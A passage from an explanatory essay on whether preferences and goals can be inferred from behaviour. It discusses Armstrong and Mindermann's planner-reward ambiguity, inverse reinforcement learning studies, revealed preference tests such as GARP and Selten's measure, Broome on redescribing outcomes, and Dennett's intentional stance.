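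They therefore need a further claim, Conjecture 9, which is that a pair that agrees with human judgements about rationality is not close to the minimum length. Their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. One is that such a pair must contain a great deal of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An adequate planner would have to reproduce the size of this effect for each product and each person. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that nobody ever makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that people are always as wrong as possible.

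Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a person's behaviour doesn't determine which of their choices are irrational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing the arguments. The order of the questions also affects what people say about their own values. So a judgement that the man is weak-willed may depend partly on who makes it and when. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, but they haven't found one.

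Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we count running time as well as length, the indifferent pair still counts as simple, because its planner only has to run the policy. If we look for the simplest reward function, we get the indifferent pair's zero function, and if we look for the simplest planner, we get the greedy one. We could exclude all three by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but someone could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

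### Kokotajlo's defence of Occam's razor

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the correct pair of planner and reward function may be the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour. If so, the degenerate pairs must be slightly longer, because each contains a program for the policy, and the shortest such program would be the correct planner running on the correct reward function. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved about the degenerate pairs.

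He thought that their arguments for the conjecture didn't count against it. Human biases are complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the issue is whether the correct pair is longer than the shortest program for that behaviour. A description that contains more information isn't necessarily longer. From the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, we can work out what would have happened if things had started differently, which we can't do from a bare record of events. The laws and initial state may still be the shortest way to write down that record. Physicists haven't finished their own long search either, and few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

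He also suspected that the argument proved too much. One could also construct degenerate theories of physics, such as an empty initial state plus a law listing every event that will ever happen. If these don't discredit Occam's razor in physics, it is not clear why degenerate pairs should discredit it in psychology.

Armstrong answered that the two cases are different. Physicists want to predict what will happen, including in experiments that nobody has run, and with unlimited data and computing power they could predict all of it. The equivalent for a person is to learn the whole policy. We would still have to divide that policy into a planner and a reward function, and every compatible pair would predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong's position seems to me the stronger one on the reversed pair in particular. Kokotajlo objected that we can add a double negation to any theory,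 and in physics we can ignore the result because both versions make the same predictions. But the choice between R and −R matters for a machine that serves someone, because the machine discards the planner and maximises the reward function, so −R would make it do the opposite.

Simplicity doesn't reliably favour the right member of each pair, even by the few bits that a double negation adds, because the language determines which member needs the extra signs. In a language designed for minimising a loss function, the anti-rational version might well be shorter.

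Armstrong compared the two kinds of pair in the conjecture to compressed files. One file unpacks into the policy, and the other into the policy and a detailed map of the person's biases. The second file must be larger unless there is a simple way to derive the map from the policy. He accepted that there might be one, but thought the failure to find it so far was evidence that none exists. Kokotajlo replied that this assumed what was in dispute.

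Kokotajlo's objection shows that the conjecture is still open, but his own hypothesis is a strong claim about how people work, since it requires the most compact description of a person to split into one part that holds their aims and another that pursues them. A commenter said they would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drove their behaviour in this way. Kokotajlo also had doubts, and expected that a mature science of the mind would describe many components and that people would keep arguing about which ones a machine should serve and which it should correct.

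He also gave an everyday example in which simplicity does seem to reveal what someone wants. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives where people can see him, and gives to charities that do little good. We could explain each of these facts by a separate weakness, or we could suppose he wants to look generous. Most people would find the second explanation more convincing because it is simpler. But both explanations assume that the man is more or less rational, which already rules out the possibility that he hates being admired and is extremely bad at avoiding it.

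### Whether there is a reward function to find

None of this shows that people lack a reward function. Suppose an engineer builds a snack robot that stores 1 for chocolate and −1 for fruit and always picks the option with the higher number. An observer who knew only the robot's policy would get the same twelve pairs as for the man, yet the stored numbers exist and cause the robot's behaviour. The same argument applies to the robot, so it can't show that the man has nothing similar in his head.

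In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong separately defends the more radical conclusion that an agent's having preferences is an interpretation we choose to adopt, not a fact about the world. We instinctively adopt much the same interpretation of each other, so it feels like a fact. He could say that the snack robot's numbers might be penalties, and that the robot is perfectly incompetent at keeping them low. Nothing in its circuits refutes this. But we can avoid the problem by agreeing to use "reward" for whatever a system's machinery acts to increase. Under this fairly harmless convention, the robot has a definite reward function. Whether people have one then depends on how the brain works, which the theorem doesn't address.

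*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another of Armstrong's posts, compares the situation to two physical theories that make identical predictions about everything. No experiment could change their relative probability, but we don't need to choose between them because we could use either one. We do need to choose between reward functions, as in the example of the host with the snacks.

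### What people say about themselves

Another reply is that observers have evidence besides people's choices. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, a commenter pointed out that people sometimes admit to watching television when a more rational version of themselves would be exercising. Such remarks describe the planner as well as the reward function, and they seem to rule out the degenerate pairs. The commenter added that if we met aliens, we could use what we know about how they evolved.

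Armstrong replied that a remark is itself an action, and we have to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. In the formalism, a policy already includes everything the man would say in every conversation. If he tells his host that he loves chocolate, he could be a rational man who loves it, or an anti-rational man who hates it and always says the opposite of what would help him.

We all reject the anti-rational version because we assume that people usually know roughly what they want and say so when they have no reason to lie. We could not have learned this from behaviour without assuming it somewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that people must share normative assumptions of some kind, because their judgements of one another often agree. Evidence about evolution or the brain does go beyond the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the details of an agent's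 program might show what the agent wants, provided we can tell what the parts of the program stand for.

### Methods that assume part of the planner

Researchers who infer rewards from real behaviour have to specify part of the planner themselves. Economists, for instance, have to explain why the same person sometimes takes chocolate and sometimes fruit in seemingly the same situation. According to Rawat and Rust, the standard approach is to assume that the person chose optimally both times but had information the observer lacked.

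*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that an incorrect model of the planner almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. It also cites a finding that, when actions are continuous, arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function.

How much we can learn about a person's preferences depends on what we assume about their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If we assume only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero over time, we can learn which option is best by copying their latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover the rewards themselves. If someone settles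 on chocolate, we learn that they like it best, but not whether they like fruit nearly as much or much less.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make progress by assuming that the person comes to choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(kR), where R is the option's reward and k measures how rational the person is. Suppose someone chooses chocolate over fruit three times out of four. Chocolate is then three times as likely to be chosen as fruit, so its reward is higher by about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) if k is 1, and by about 0.55 if k is 2. If k were −1, chocolate's reward would be about 1.1 lower than fruit's, but the model doesn't allow k to be negative, and this restriction excludes the anti-rational reading.

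Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine evidence from several people, none of whom needs to be optimal. The researcher declares in advance how far from optimal each person could be. Suppose the rewards for chocolate and fruit must be positive and add up to 1, and we declare the man's choices to be at most 0.2 worse than the best. Then chocolate must be worth at least 0.4. If we declare that his choices could be up to 1 worse, every reward function fits again. Each further person can only narrow the range, and Kim and colleagues prove that with suitable people it closes in on reward functions under which the truly optimal policy is best. The proof depends on the declared limits being correct, which the behaviour cannot guarantee. Even if they are correct, the constraints never exclude a constant reward function, so the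 method needs an additional rule to avoid choosing one.

An observer may also be unsure whether a person perceives the results of their choices correctly. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model someone who tries several options repeatedly and learns from how well each seems to turn out. If the person misperceives the results in a fixed way, their choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased person in a different environment. In an extreme case, the person experiences every success as a failure and vice versa. If chocolate really satisfies them 20 per cent of the time and fruit 80 per cent, they will gradually settle on chocolate, just as an unbiased person would if the figures were reversed. In simulations with milder misperceptions, several classification methods did no better than chance at using people's choices to distinguish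 biased from unbiased people.

Biechy and colleagues found that intervening can help reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results from an option they already trust. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In their simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types fairly reliably. The test works because the observer knows beforehand that the person is one of two types, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. If any planner were possible, the response to repeated failure would just be more behaviour that fits every reward function. The test can also miss a fixed misperception. If someone sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures reveal nothing about their bias.

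Schwarzer and colleagues avoid describing the planner by training a neural network to infer reward functions from behaviour, using examples for which they already know the true reward function. In a simulated task in which a robot arm had to pick up and move an object, the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal. A second robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. The method also worked with demonstrators that always reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was consistent enough to undo.

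So we can infer an anti-rational demonstrator's rewards if we have enough labelled examples of anti-rational behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues took their labels from the simulator, which they had programmed with the true rewards. They describe learning from estimated rewards as an important open problem. To use the method on the man with the chocolate, we would need a set of people who choose as he does and whose real preferences we already know.

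## Making a claim about preferences testable by limiting what can be preferred

The pen's utility function fitted perfectly because it could depend on anything, including the number of clicks so far. Economists who study shopping avoid this problem by deciding in advance what a person's preferences may be about. They usually assume that a shopper cares only about how much of each good she gets, and that she prefers more to less. Under these assumptions, some records of purchases fit no utility function.

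Paul Samuelson introduced this approach, known as *revealed preference*, in 1938. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace how this idea became a practical test. Samuelson compared baskets in pairs, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the comparison to cycles of any length. Both assumed that the observer knew what the shopper would buy at every possible set of prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out what an observer can conclude from a finite list of purchases, and Hal Varian later renamed Afriat's condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

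### A shopper whose purchases conflict

Suppose a shopper has $10 each day and spends it all on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and she buys four apples and two pears, written (4, 2). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys (2, 4).

On Monday, (2, 4) would have cost only $8. She could have bought it and had $2 left for more fruit, so if she prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4). But on Tuesday, (4, 2) would have cost only $8, so she must also prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2). No utility function that rises with the quantity of fruit can give each basket a higher number than the other.

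If she had bought (2, 6) on Monday and (6, 2) on Tuesday, there would have been no conflict. Each basket would have cost $14 on the other day, so she would not have turned one down for the other.

GARP applies the same reasoning to any number of goods and purchases. Write pᵗ for the prices at purchase t, xᵗ for the basket she bought, and pᵗ·x for what a basket x would have cost at those prices. The basket xᵗ is *revealed preferred* to xˢ if pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·xˢ, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. GARP then requires that

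if xᵗ is revealed preferred to xˢ, then pˢ·xˢ ≤ pˢ·xᵗ

In words, when she bought xˢ, the basket she had shown she liked at least as much must not have been cheaper.

Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with quantity will satisfy GARP. Afriat's theorem adds the converse. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits every purchase, and it can be continuous, strictly increasing and concave (roughly, extra units add less and less). Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe GARP as the only consequence of utility maximisation for such data. So if a record passes, no other test of the same record could show that the shopper isn't a maximiser.

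The proof constructs the function. For each purchase we look for a number uᵗ, the utility of the basket, and a positive number λᵗ, the extra utility of another dollar, such that

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of purchases s and t

For the shopper who bought (2, 6) and (6, 2), we can set both utilities to 10 and both λs to 1. The utility of a apples and b pears is then the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b. On Monday her fruit costs 2a + b dollars, so no basket she can afford has a utility above 10, which is the utility of (2, 6). The same is true of (6, 2) on Tuesday. For the shopper whose purchases conflict, the inequalities require u² ≤ u¹ − 2λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 2λ². They have no solution because each basket would need a lower utility than the other.

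A record that passes also lets us predict purchases we haven't seen, which the pen's table did not do for a dry pen. Suppose that on Wednesday both fruits cost $1 and the consistent shopper has $8, just enough for either of her earlier baskets. If she bought one apple and seven pears, she would reveal that she likes that basket at least as much as (2, 6). That would contradict her choice on Monday, when she spent $10 on (2, 6) although (1, 7) cost $9. To remain consistent she must buy between two and six apples, which rules out half of the baskets on her new budget line.

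The attribution therefore has content, but it is not unique. If we add 3 to either of the two expressions, the function still fits both purchases, but it ranks (2, 6) above (6, 2) when we change the first expression and below it when we change the second. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, note that many preferences usually fit the same data, although more purchases narrow the range. Passing the test is also no evidence that the aims are good. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using GARP to evaluate and train language models, but warns that a model could satisfy every axiom of this kind and have a terrible utility function.

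### Measuring the size of a violation

A shopper fails GARP whether her choices waste a cent or half her money. Afriat's *efficiency index* measures how serious the inconsistency is. To compute it, we count the basket she chose as preferred to one she rejected only if the rejected basket would have cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the highest e at which her choices satisfy GARP.

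On each day, the first shopper spent $10 and rejected a basket that would have cost $8. If e is above 0.8, both comparisons count and her purchases conflict. At 0.8, the rejected baskets no longer count as strictly cheaper, so the conflict disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8. Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret the shortfall as waste, since she could have reached the same utility with 80 per cent of the money.

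A related measure is how much a trader could make from her. On Monday the trader buys (2, 4) for $8 and swaps it for her (4, 2), which is worth $10, relying on the preference she will show on Tuesday. On Tuesday the trader makes the opposite swap and gains another $2. The trader gains $4 in total, or 20 per cent of the $20 she spent. This is the loss described in coherence arguments, but here we have ruled out in advance the reply that she enjoys trading in circles.

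Andrews points out that the efficiency index can miss a violation when two baskets cost exactly the same. Suppose the shopper bought (4, 2) on Monday and three and a third of each fruit on Tuesday. The second basket would have cost exactly $10 on Monday, and (4, 2) would have cost $8 on Tuesday, so she violates GARP. But lowering e by any amount removes the first comparison, so her index is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the tester draws the prices at random from a continuous range and the shopper always spends her whole budget.

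### How much a pass proves

The two shopping days are a weak test. A shopper's purchases conflict only if, on both days, she spends more than two-thirds of her money on whichever fruit is more expensive that day. Someone who chose at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely, would do this with probability 1/3 each day, so she would fail the test only one time in nine.

So if we initially thought a shopper was equally likely to be a maximiser or a random chooser, a pass should raise our probability that she is a maximiser only from 50 to 53 per cent. Repetition makes the test stronger: a random chooser who makes ten purchases at each set of prices passes only about 3 per cent of the time. But more data doesn't help if the budgets are badly chosen. If the shopper's income had been $30 on Tuesday, she couldn't have afforded any of Tuesday's possible baskets on Monday, and no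 pair of purchases could have conflicted.

Reinhard Selten's measure of *predictive success* takes this into account. He designed it for theories that predict only that the outcome will fall within some set, and Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, defines it as

m = r − a

where r is the share of observed cases that fit the theory and a is the size of the predicted set relative to all possible outcomes. When economists apply it to shopping, a is usually the share of random choosers who would pass. A shopper who passes our two-day test scores 1 − 8/9, or 1/9, and one who fails scores −8/9. A large group of random choosers would score about 0, although eight in nine of them pass.

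The score depends on what we mean by choosing at random. A shopper who spends a random share of her money on apples, but always between 40 and 60 per cent, can never fail this test. If we compared real shoppers with shoppers like her, passing would count for nothing. Crawford and De Rock say there is no obvious benchmark, and report that some researchers now draw the random choices from purchases that people actually made.

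The usual benchmark, in which every affordable basket is equally likely, comes from Gary Becker's 1962 article *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*. Becker asked whether the law of demand, which holds that people buy less of a good when its price rises, depends on people being rational. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and the Becker Irrationality Argument*, explains that Becker considered two kinds of irrational consumer, those who choose at random and those who try to keep buying what they bought before, and concluded that the law holds for both.

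A large crowd of random choosers spends half its money on apples on average, whatever apples cost. With $10 each, they buy an average of 2.5 apples when apples cost $2, and 5 when they cost $1. Peck (2006) shows that their average purchases are the same as those of a single person maximising an ordinary utility function. The average baskets on our two days would be (2.5, 5) and (5, 2.5), which don't conflict. The crowd therefore passes GARP, even though one in nine of its members fails and none of them has any preferences.

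The other kind of consumer obeys the law of demand because price changes alter what people can afford. When apples become more expensive, some baskets with many apples are no longer affordable, and people who would have repeated their last purchase have to cut back. According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, partly because Becker assumed that consumers take prices as given. That objection may matter for explaining where prices come from, but we still can't infer buyers' preferences from a falling demand curve.

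Some economists have used Becker's result to argue that it is enough for people to behave as if they were maximisers. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* calls this defence weak in several ways, and surveys six experiments that used his random choosers as the rival hypothesis. The comparison can give very different results for the same people. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025), 77 per cent of participants counted as approximate maximisers in one experiment, but only 23 per cent did on their shopping records.

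### Tests that nearly everyone passes

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, brought Selten's measure into the study of household spending. They observed that when data pass a revealed preference test, it is hard to know whether the result is a success for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". In the 2010 working paper, they applied the measure to a large panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that using it could radically change economists' view of how well the theory performs.

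Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, shows how large the change can be. He used eight consecutive quarters of spending by 671 Spanish households, all of which bought tobacco throughout, and tested four theories about them. The simplest is that a household maximises the same utility function each quarter, which is what GARP tests. The life-cycle theory also requires the household to plan its spending sensibly over time. The last two theories relax the life-cycle one, by letting utility depend either on the previous quarter's tobacco or on a stock of addiction that builds up and wears off. We can work out the pass rates from the scores he reports:

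| Theory | Households that pass | Random choosers that pass | Difference (r − a) | Ratio (r/a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same utility each quarter (GARP) | 92% | 91% | 0.012 | 1.01 |
| Life-cycle planning | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.001 | 6.67 |
| Planning with a tobacco habit | 26% | 23% | 0.033 | 1.15 |
| Planning with a stock of addiction | 53% | 38% | 0.151 | 1.40 |

The 92 per cent pass rate is weak evidence for utility maximisation, because random choosers pass almost as often. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.008 to 0.033, which includes zero. The theory with a stock of addiction fits far fewer households but has much stronger evidence behind it, since its interval runs from 0.113 to 0.188 and so lies entirely above zero.

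The life-cycle row shows why it matters how we combine the two rates. One household out of 671 (0.15 per cent) passes, but the life-cycle theory easily scores best of the four on the ratio r/a, which Selten also considered. The ratio is high only because random choosers pass even less often, and its confidence interval is very wide.

These results show that eight quarters of ordinary spending contain very little evidence about whether the households had stable preferences. They may well have had them, since a maximiser would pass the GARP test too. Prices may not have varied enough to make the budgets cross, which is the same problem as giving our shopper $30 on Tuesday.

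### Removing a conflict by describing the options more finely

So far the observer has decided what the shopper may care about. Suppose she objects that the record is incomplete, because on Tuesday she also bought a punnet of cherries, and cherries cost $3 a punnet on Monday. Her whole Tuesday basket would then have cost $11 on Monday, when she had only $10, so her choices don't conflict. Crawford and De Rock report Varian's general result that if all the prices or all the quantities of just one good are missing, we can always fill them in so that the record passes, which makes the claim untestable again.

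She doesn't need the cherries if she can redescribe the fruit. She might say that an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday are different things to her, or that she enjoys apples more when they are expensive. Her two purchases would then involve different options, so they couldn't contradict each other.

The philosopher John Broome turned this problem into an argument about rationality. In his example, a man named Maurice is offered different pairs of holidays. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He chooses staying at home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. This looks like a cycle, and cycles violate transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

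Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is different from staying at home after turning down the mountains, since only the second is cowardly. That gives him four options, which he can rank from best to worst without a cycle: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice. His ranking implies that he prefers staying at home without cowardice to staying at home with it, but nobody could offer him that choice, so we can't test this preference by watching what he does.

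Maurice's reply seems reasonable, but anyone could defend any choice in a similar way. Filipović notes in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that philosophers often defend transitivity against counterexamples by describing the outcomes in more detail, and that Broome warned this could make the requirements of rationality vacuous. The twitching robot is the extreme case, because each twitch at each moment counts as a separate outcome.

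In *Can a Humean be moderate* (1993), Broome aimed the argument at followers of David Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational in itself. An *extreme Humean* thinks no combination of preferences is irrational either, while a *moderate Humean* agrees with most decision theorists that some combinations are. Broome argued that the moderate position is unstable. If people may distinguish outcomes however they like, the moderate's extra condition rules out no set of choices. If they may not, some outcomes must count as too alike for it to be rational to prefer one to the other. But then a single preference can be irrational, which Humeans deny.

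Broome accepted the second alternative. He proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to care about cowardice, so Maurice is consistent. It usually isn't reasonable to care about the day of the week, so the shopper can't defend her choices as consistent by pointing out that she bought some of her apples on a Monday. This is a normative assumption, and an observer would have to make it before testing whether a person's preferences are consistent.

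*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) objects that Broome wants decision theory to do something outside its scope. The theory assumes that the description of a choice already captures everything that matters to the person choosing, so it doesn't determine which descriptions are legitimate. On this view, a moderate Humean can let Maurice say what matters to him and apply transitivity to the outcomes as he sees them, without ever calling an individual preference irrational.

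This is a good answer for a person who knows what matters to them and wants to check their own consistency, but it doesn't help an observer who has only a record of behaviour, because the same record is consistent under one description and inconsistent under another. Broome's remedy has a different problem when we are asking whether a system has preferences at all. Suppose a collector will always pay ten cents to exchange an ordinary $10 note for one whose serial number is prime. If there is no good reason to care about prime numbers, the remedy treats the two notes as the same outcome, and she appears to be paying for nothing. Yet she clearly prefers some notes to others, and once we know about the primes we can predict every exchange she will make.

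We can use Selten's measure to judge such distinctions without deciding whether they are reasonable. If we treat every purchase as a unique outcome, every household passes and so does every random chooser, so the score is zero. Adding a new object of preference is worthwhile only if it raises the pass rate more for real cases than for random ones. Compared with plain life-cycle planning, including the stock of addiction raised the pass rate by about 52 percentage points for households and 38 for random choosers, so it was worth adding by this standard.

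The observer still has to propose the distinctions before seeing the data they will explain. Andrews makes several such decisions in his plan for testing language models. If a model chooses differently when a problem is reworded, he counts that as an inconsistency, which rules out preferences about wording. He allows a model to choose differently in different roles, and tests for consistency only within a role. A critic could make either decision differently, and a model that failed under Andrews's description might pass under the critic's. Anyone who formally measures goal-directedness must likewise choose which variables a goal may concern.

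## Attributing goals when it helps prediction

Daniel Dennett's test for having goals is whether attributing them to a system improves our predictions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) held that a system has beliefs and desires, in the fullest sense of the words, if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. An economist has to decide what a shopper's preferences may be about before testing whether they are consistent, but Dennett's test leaves this open.

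*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We know which way the mouse will go, even if we have never studied mice in mazes, because we suppose that it sees both, wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat.

The method has rules, so we can't choose beliefs and desires just to fit what we have seen. We attribute the beliefs the system ought to have, mostly truths that matter to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn. We also attribute the desires it ought to have, which for people begin with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation, such as that someone lied to the man. We then predict that the system will do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. These rules prevent us from saying that the robot believes any other action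 will make it fail, unless its experience could have taught it that.

The word "ought" shows that these are normative assumptions. Dennett needs them because success at prediction can't distinguish the rational man who likes chocolate from the anti-rational man who hates it. He avoids this problem by starting from perfect rationality and revising it downwards as circumstances require. His condition can therefore answer the complaint that attributions of goals are empty, but only someone who accepts that starting point will find that it also answers Armstrong's complaint that they are not unique.

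### The three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we make predictions from its physical makeup and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, we ignore its materials and assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, we need the physical stance again, because the clock may no longer work as designed. From the *intentional stance*, we ignore the design as well and work out what a rational agent with suitable beliefs and desires would do.

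Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but adds a way to be wrong each time. A prediction about a game-playing machine from the design stance fails if the machine breaks down, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the machine works as designed but the design makes it play badly. The intentional stance is therefore worth taking when we have reason to expect a good design and the other two stances are impractical.

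### From a stone to a chess computer

Dennett (2007), in *Intentional Systems Theory*, illustrates the physical stance with a dropped stone. If it falls 20 metres, we can predict from the law of gravity that it will land after about two seconds. Adding that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will land, and can mislead us. A rock that rolls into a hollow halfway down a hill stays there, whereas something that wanted to reach the bottom would try to get over the rim. Saying that the rock only wants to move downhill from where it is would fit its behaviour, but would add nothing to what we can already predict from gravity.

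In a lecture, Dennett raised the example of a lectern as an objection to his own view. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose the belief and desire to match. The goal also leads to a wrong prediction if someone pushes the lectern into the corridor. An agent that wanted to be at the centre would come back, but the lectern would stay in the corridor, and to keep the goal we would have to add that it now believes the corridor is the centre.

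Attributing a goal to a thermostat helps a little with prediction. A tenant who doesn't know how thermostats work can predict that the boiler will come on if she opens a window in January, by supposing that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20° and will notice that it is colder. But a mechanical rule, such as "the switch closes below 19° and opens above 21°", is just as short and gives the same prediction. The rule is also a better guide to what the thermostat won't do, such as look for another way to warm the room if the boiler breaks.

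Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case, with perhaps half a dozen possible beliefs and fewer desires. He says even this is generous, because the device has no concept of heat. The same device, connected to other equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. But suppose engineers give it a camera that can recognise people shivering, enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing. It would then have many ways of detecting cold and dealing with it, and would be useless for controlling a train. Dennett thinks there is no single point in this series at which real beliefs appear. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), compared counting the simple thermostat as a believer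 to including 1 in the number system.

The chess computer is the case that best fits Dennett's condition. As Fernandez noted, we usually predict its moves better by asking what would win than by working through its code. Dennett wrote that by 1971 the best programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code. If only six of 30 legal moves have any merit, assuming that the program is trying to win raises the chance of guessing its move from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 6. We can use the same goal to make predictions in every position, and for programs that share no code. A much weaker opponent can't work out the program's best move, but can still predict that it will win.

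### Martians who don't need the stance

Anyone able to use a mechanical description of the chess computer could make all the same predictions from it. Attributing a goal seems to help only because of our limitations, so whether a system has goals may depend on who is watching. An engineer doesn't need to think about what a thermostat wants, and a much cleverer engineer might not need to think about what a chess program wants either. In 1971 Dennett appeared to accept this, since he described something as an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to predict it. Ten years later he thought it intolerable that a creature could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He argued that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

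The philosopher Robert Nozick had pressed the objection with a thought experiment about Martians. They are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do from the movements of particles, including the Dow Jones index's closing figure days in advance. People are to them what thermostats are to engineers. Nozick asked whether we would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. They would still miss the pattern if they didn't know that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

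He also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer a call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away. If the Martian doesn't understand beliefs and desires, the human's success will look like magic to it.

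Dennett noticed a flaw in this story. A Martian who bets with a human is already treating the human as having beliefs. Dennett suggested fixing this by having the human be in disguise, but he also concluded from the flaw that anyone who observes, predicts and communicates has to take the intentional stance towards themselves, so the Martians can't lack the idea altogether.

Dennett's reply works against the claim that our beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder. But the stockbroker example isn't enough by itself, because he compares the ways of ordering shares to the different devices that will work as a spark plug, and spark plugs have no beliefs. His argument also depends on the pattern being one that we can describe only in terms of beliefs and desires. The reply also changes the condition for having beliefs. A Martian can predict us at least as well without the intentional stance,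 so what makes us believers must be the pattern, whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. That requires an account of when a pattern is really there.

### Patterns that compress the data

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what makes a pattern real, using pictures of 900 dots. A computer program printed each picture as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, and then added different amounts of random noise. Any such picture can be described by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than this, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

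Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the bars. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, there are nine exceptions, and giving the position of each takes 10 bits, so the whole description takes 190 bits. If 25 per cent are wrong, an efficient code can specify the exceptions in about 730 bits, although listing them one at a time would take more than 900. The total is then about 830 bits, and the bars are still a real pattern. If half the dots are wrong, the exceptions take about 900 bits, and including the bars makes the description longer.

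Dennett connected this with beliefs using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a large grid is either on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If three are on, the cell will be on. If two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. These rules are the world's entire physics, so anyone can predict it as perfectly as the Martians predict ours. Yet one can arrange the cells so that they work as a computer and play chess. This might take ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen about three kilometres wide. Someone who knew how the cells represented the pieces could predict the next move by asking what White ought to play, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

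That observer needs a code for reading moves from cells, but with a contrived enough code we could read a game of chess into the raindrops on a window. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes judging a pattern by how difficult it is to interpret the system faithfully as having it. If the system has the pattern clearly enough, a short program can do the interpreting. This would exclude the raindrops, because the program would have to list each arrangement of drops next to the move it was supposed to mean, much like the pen's table.

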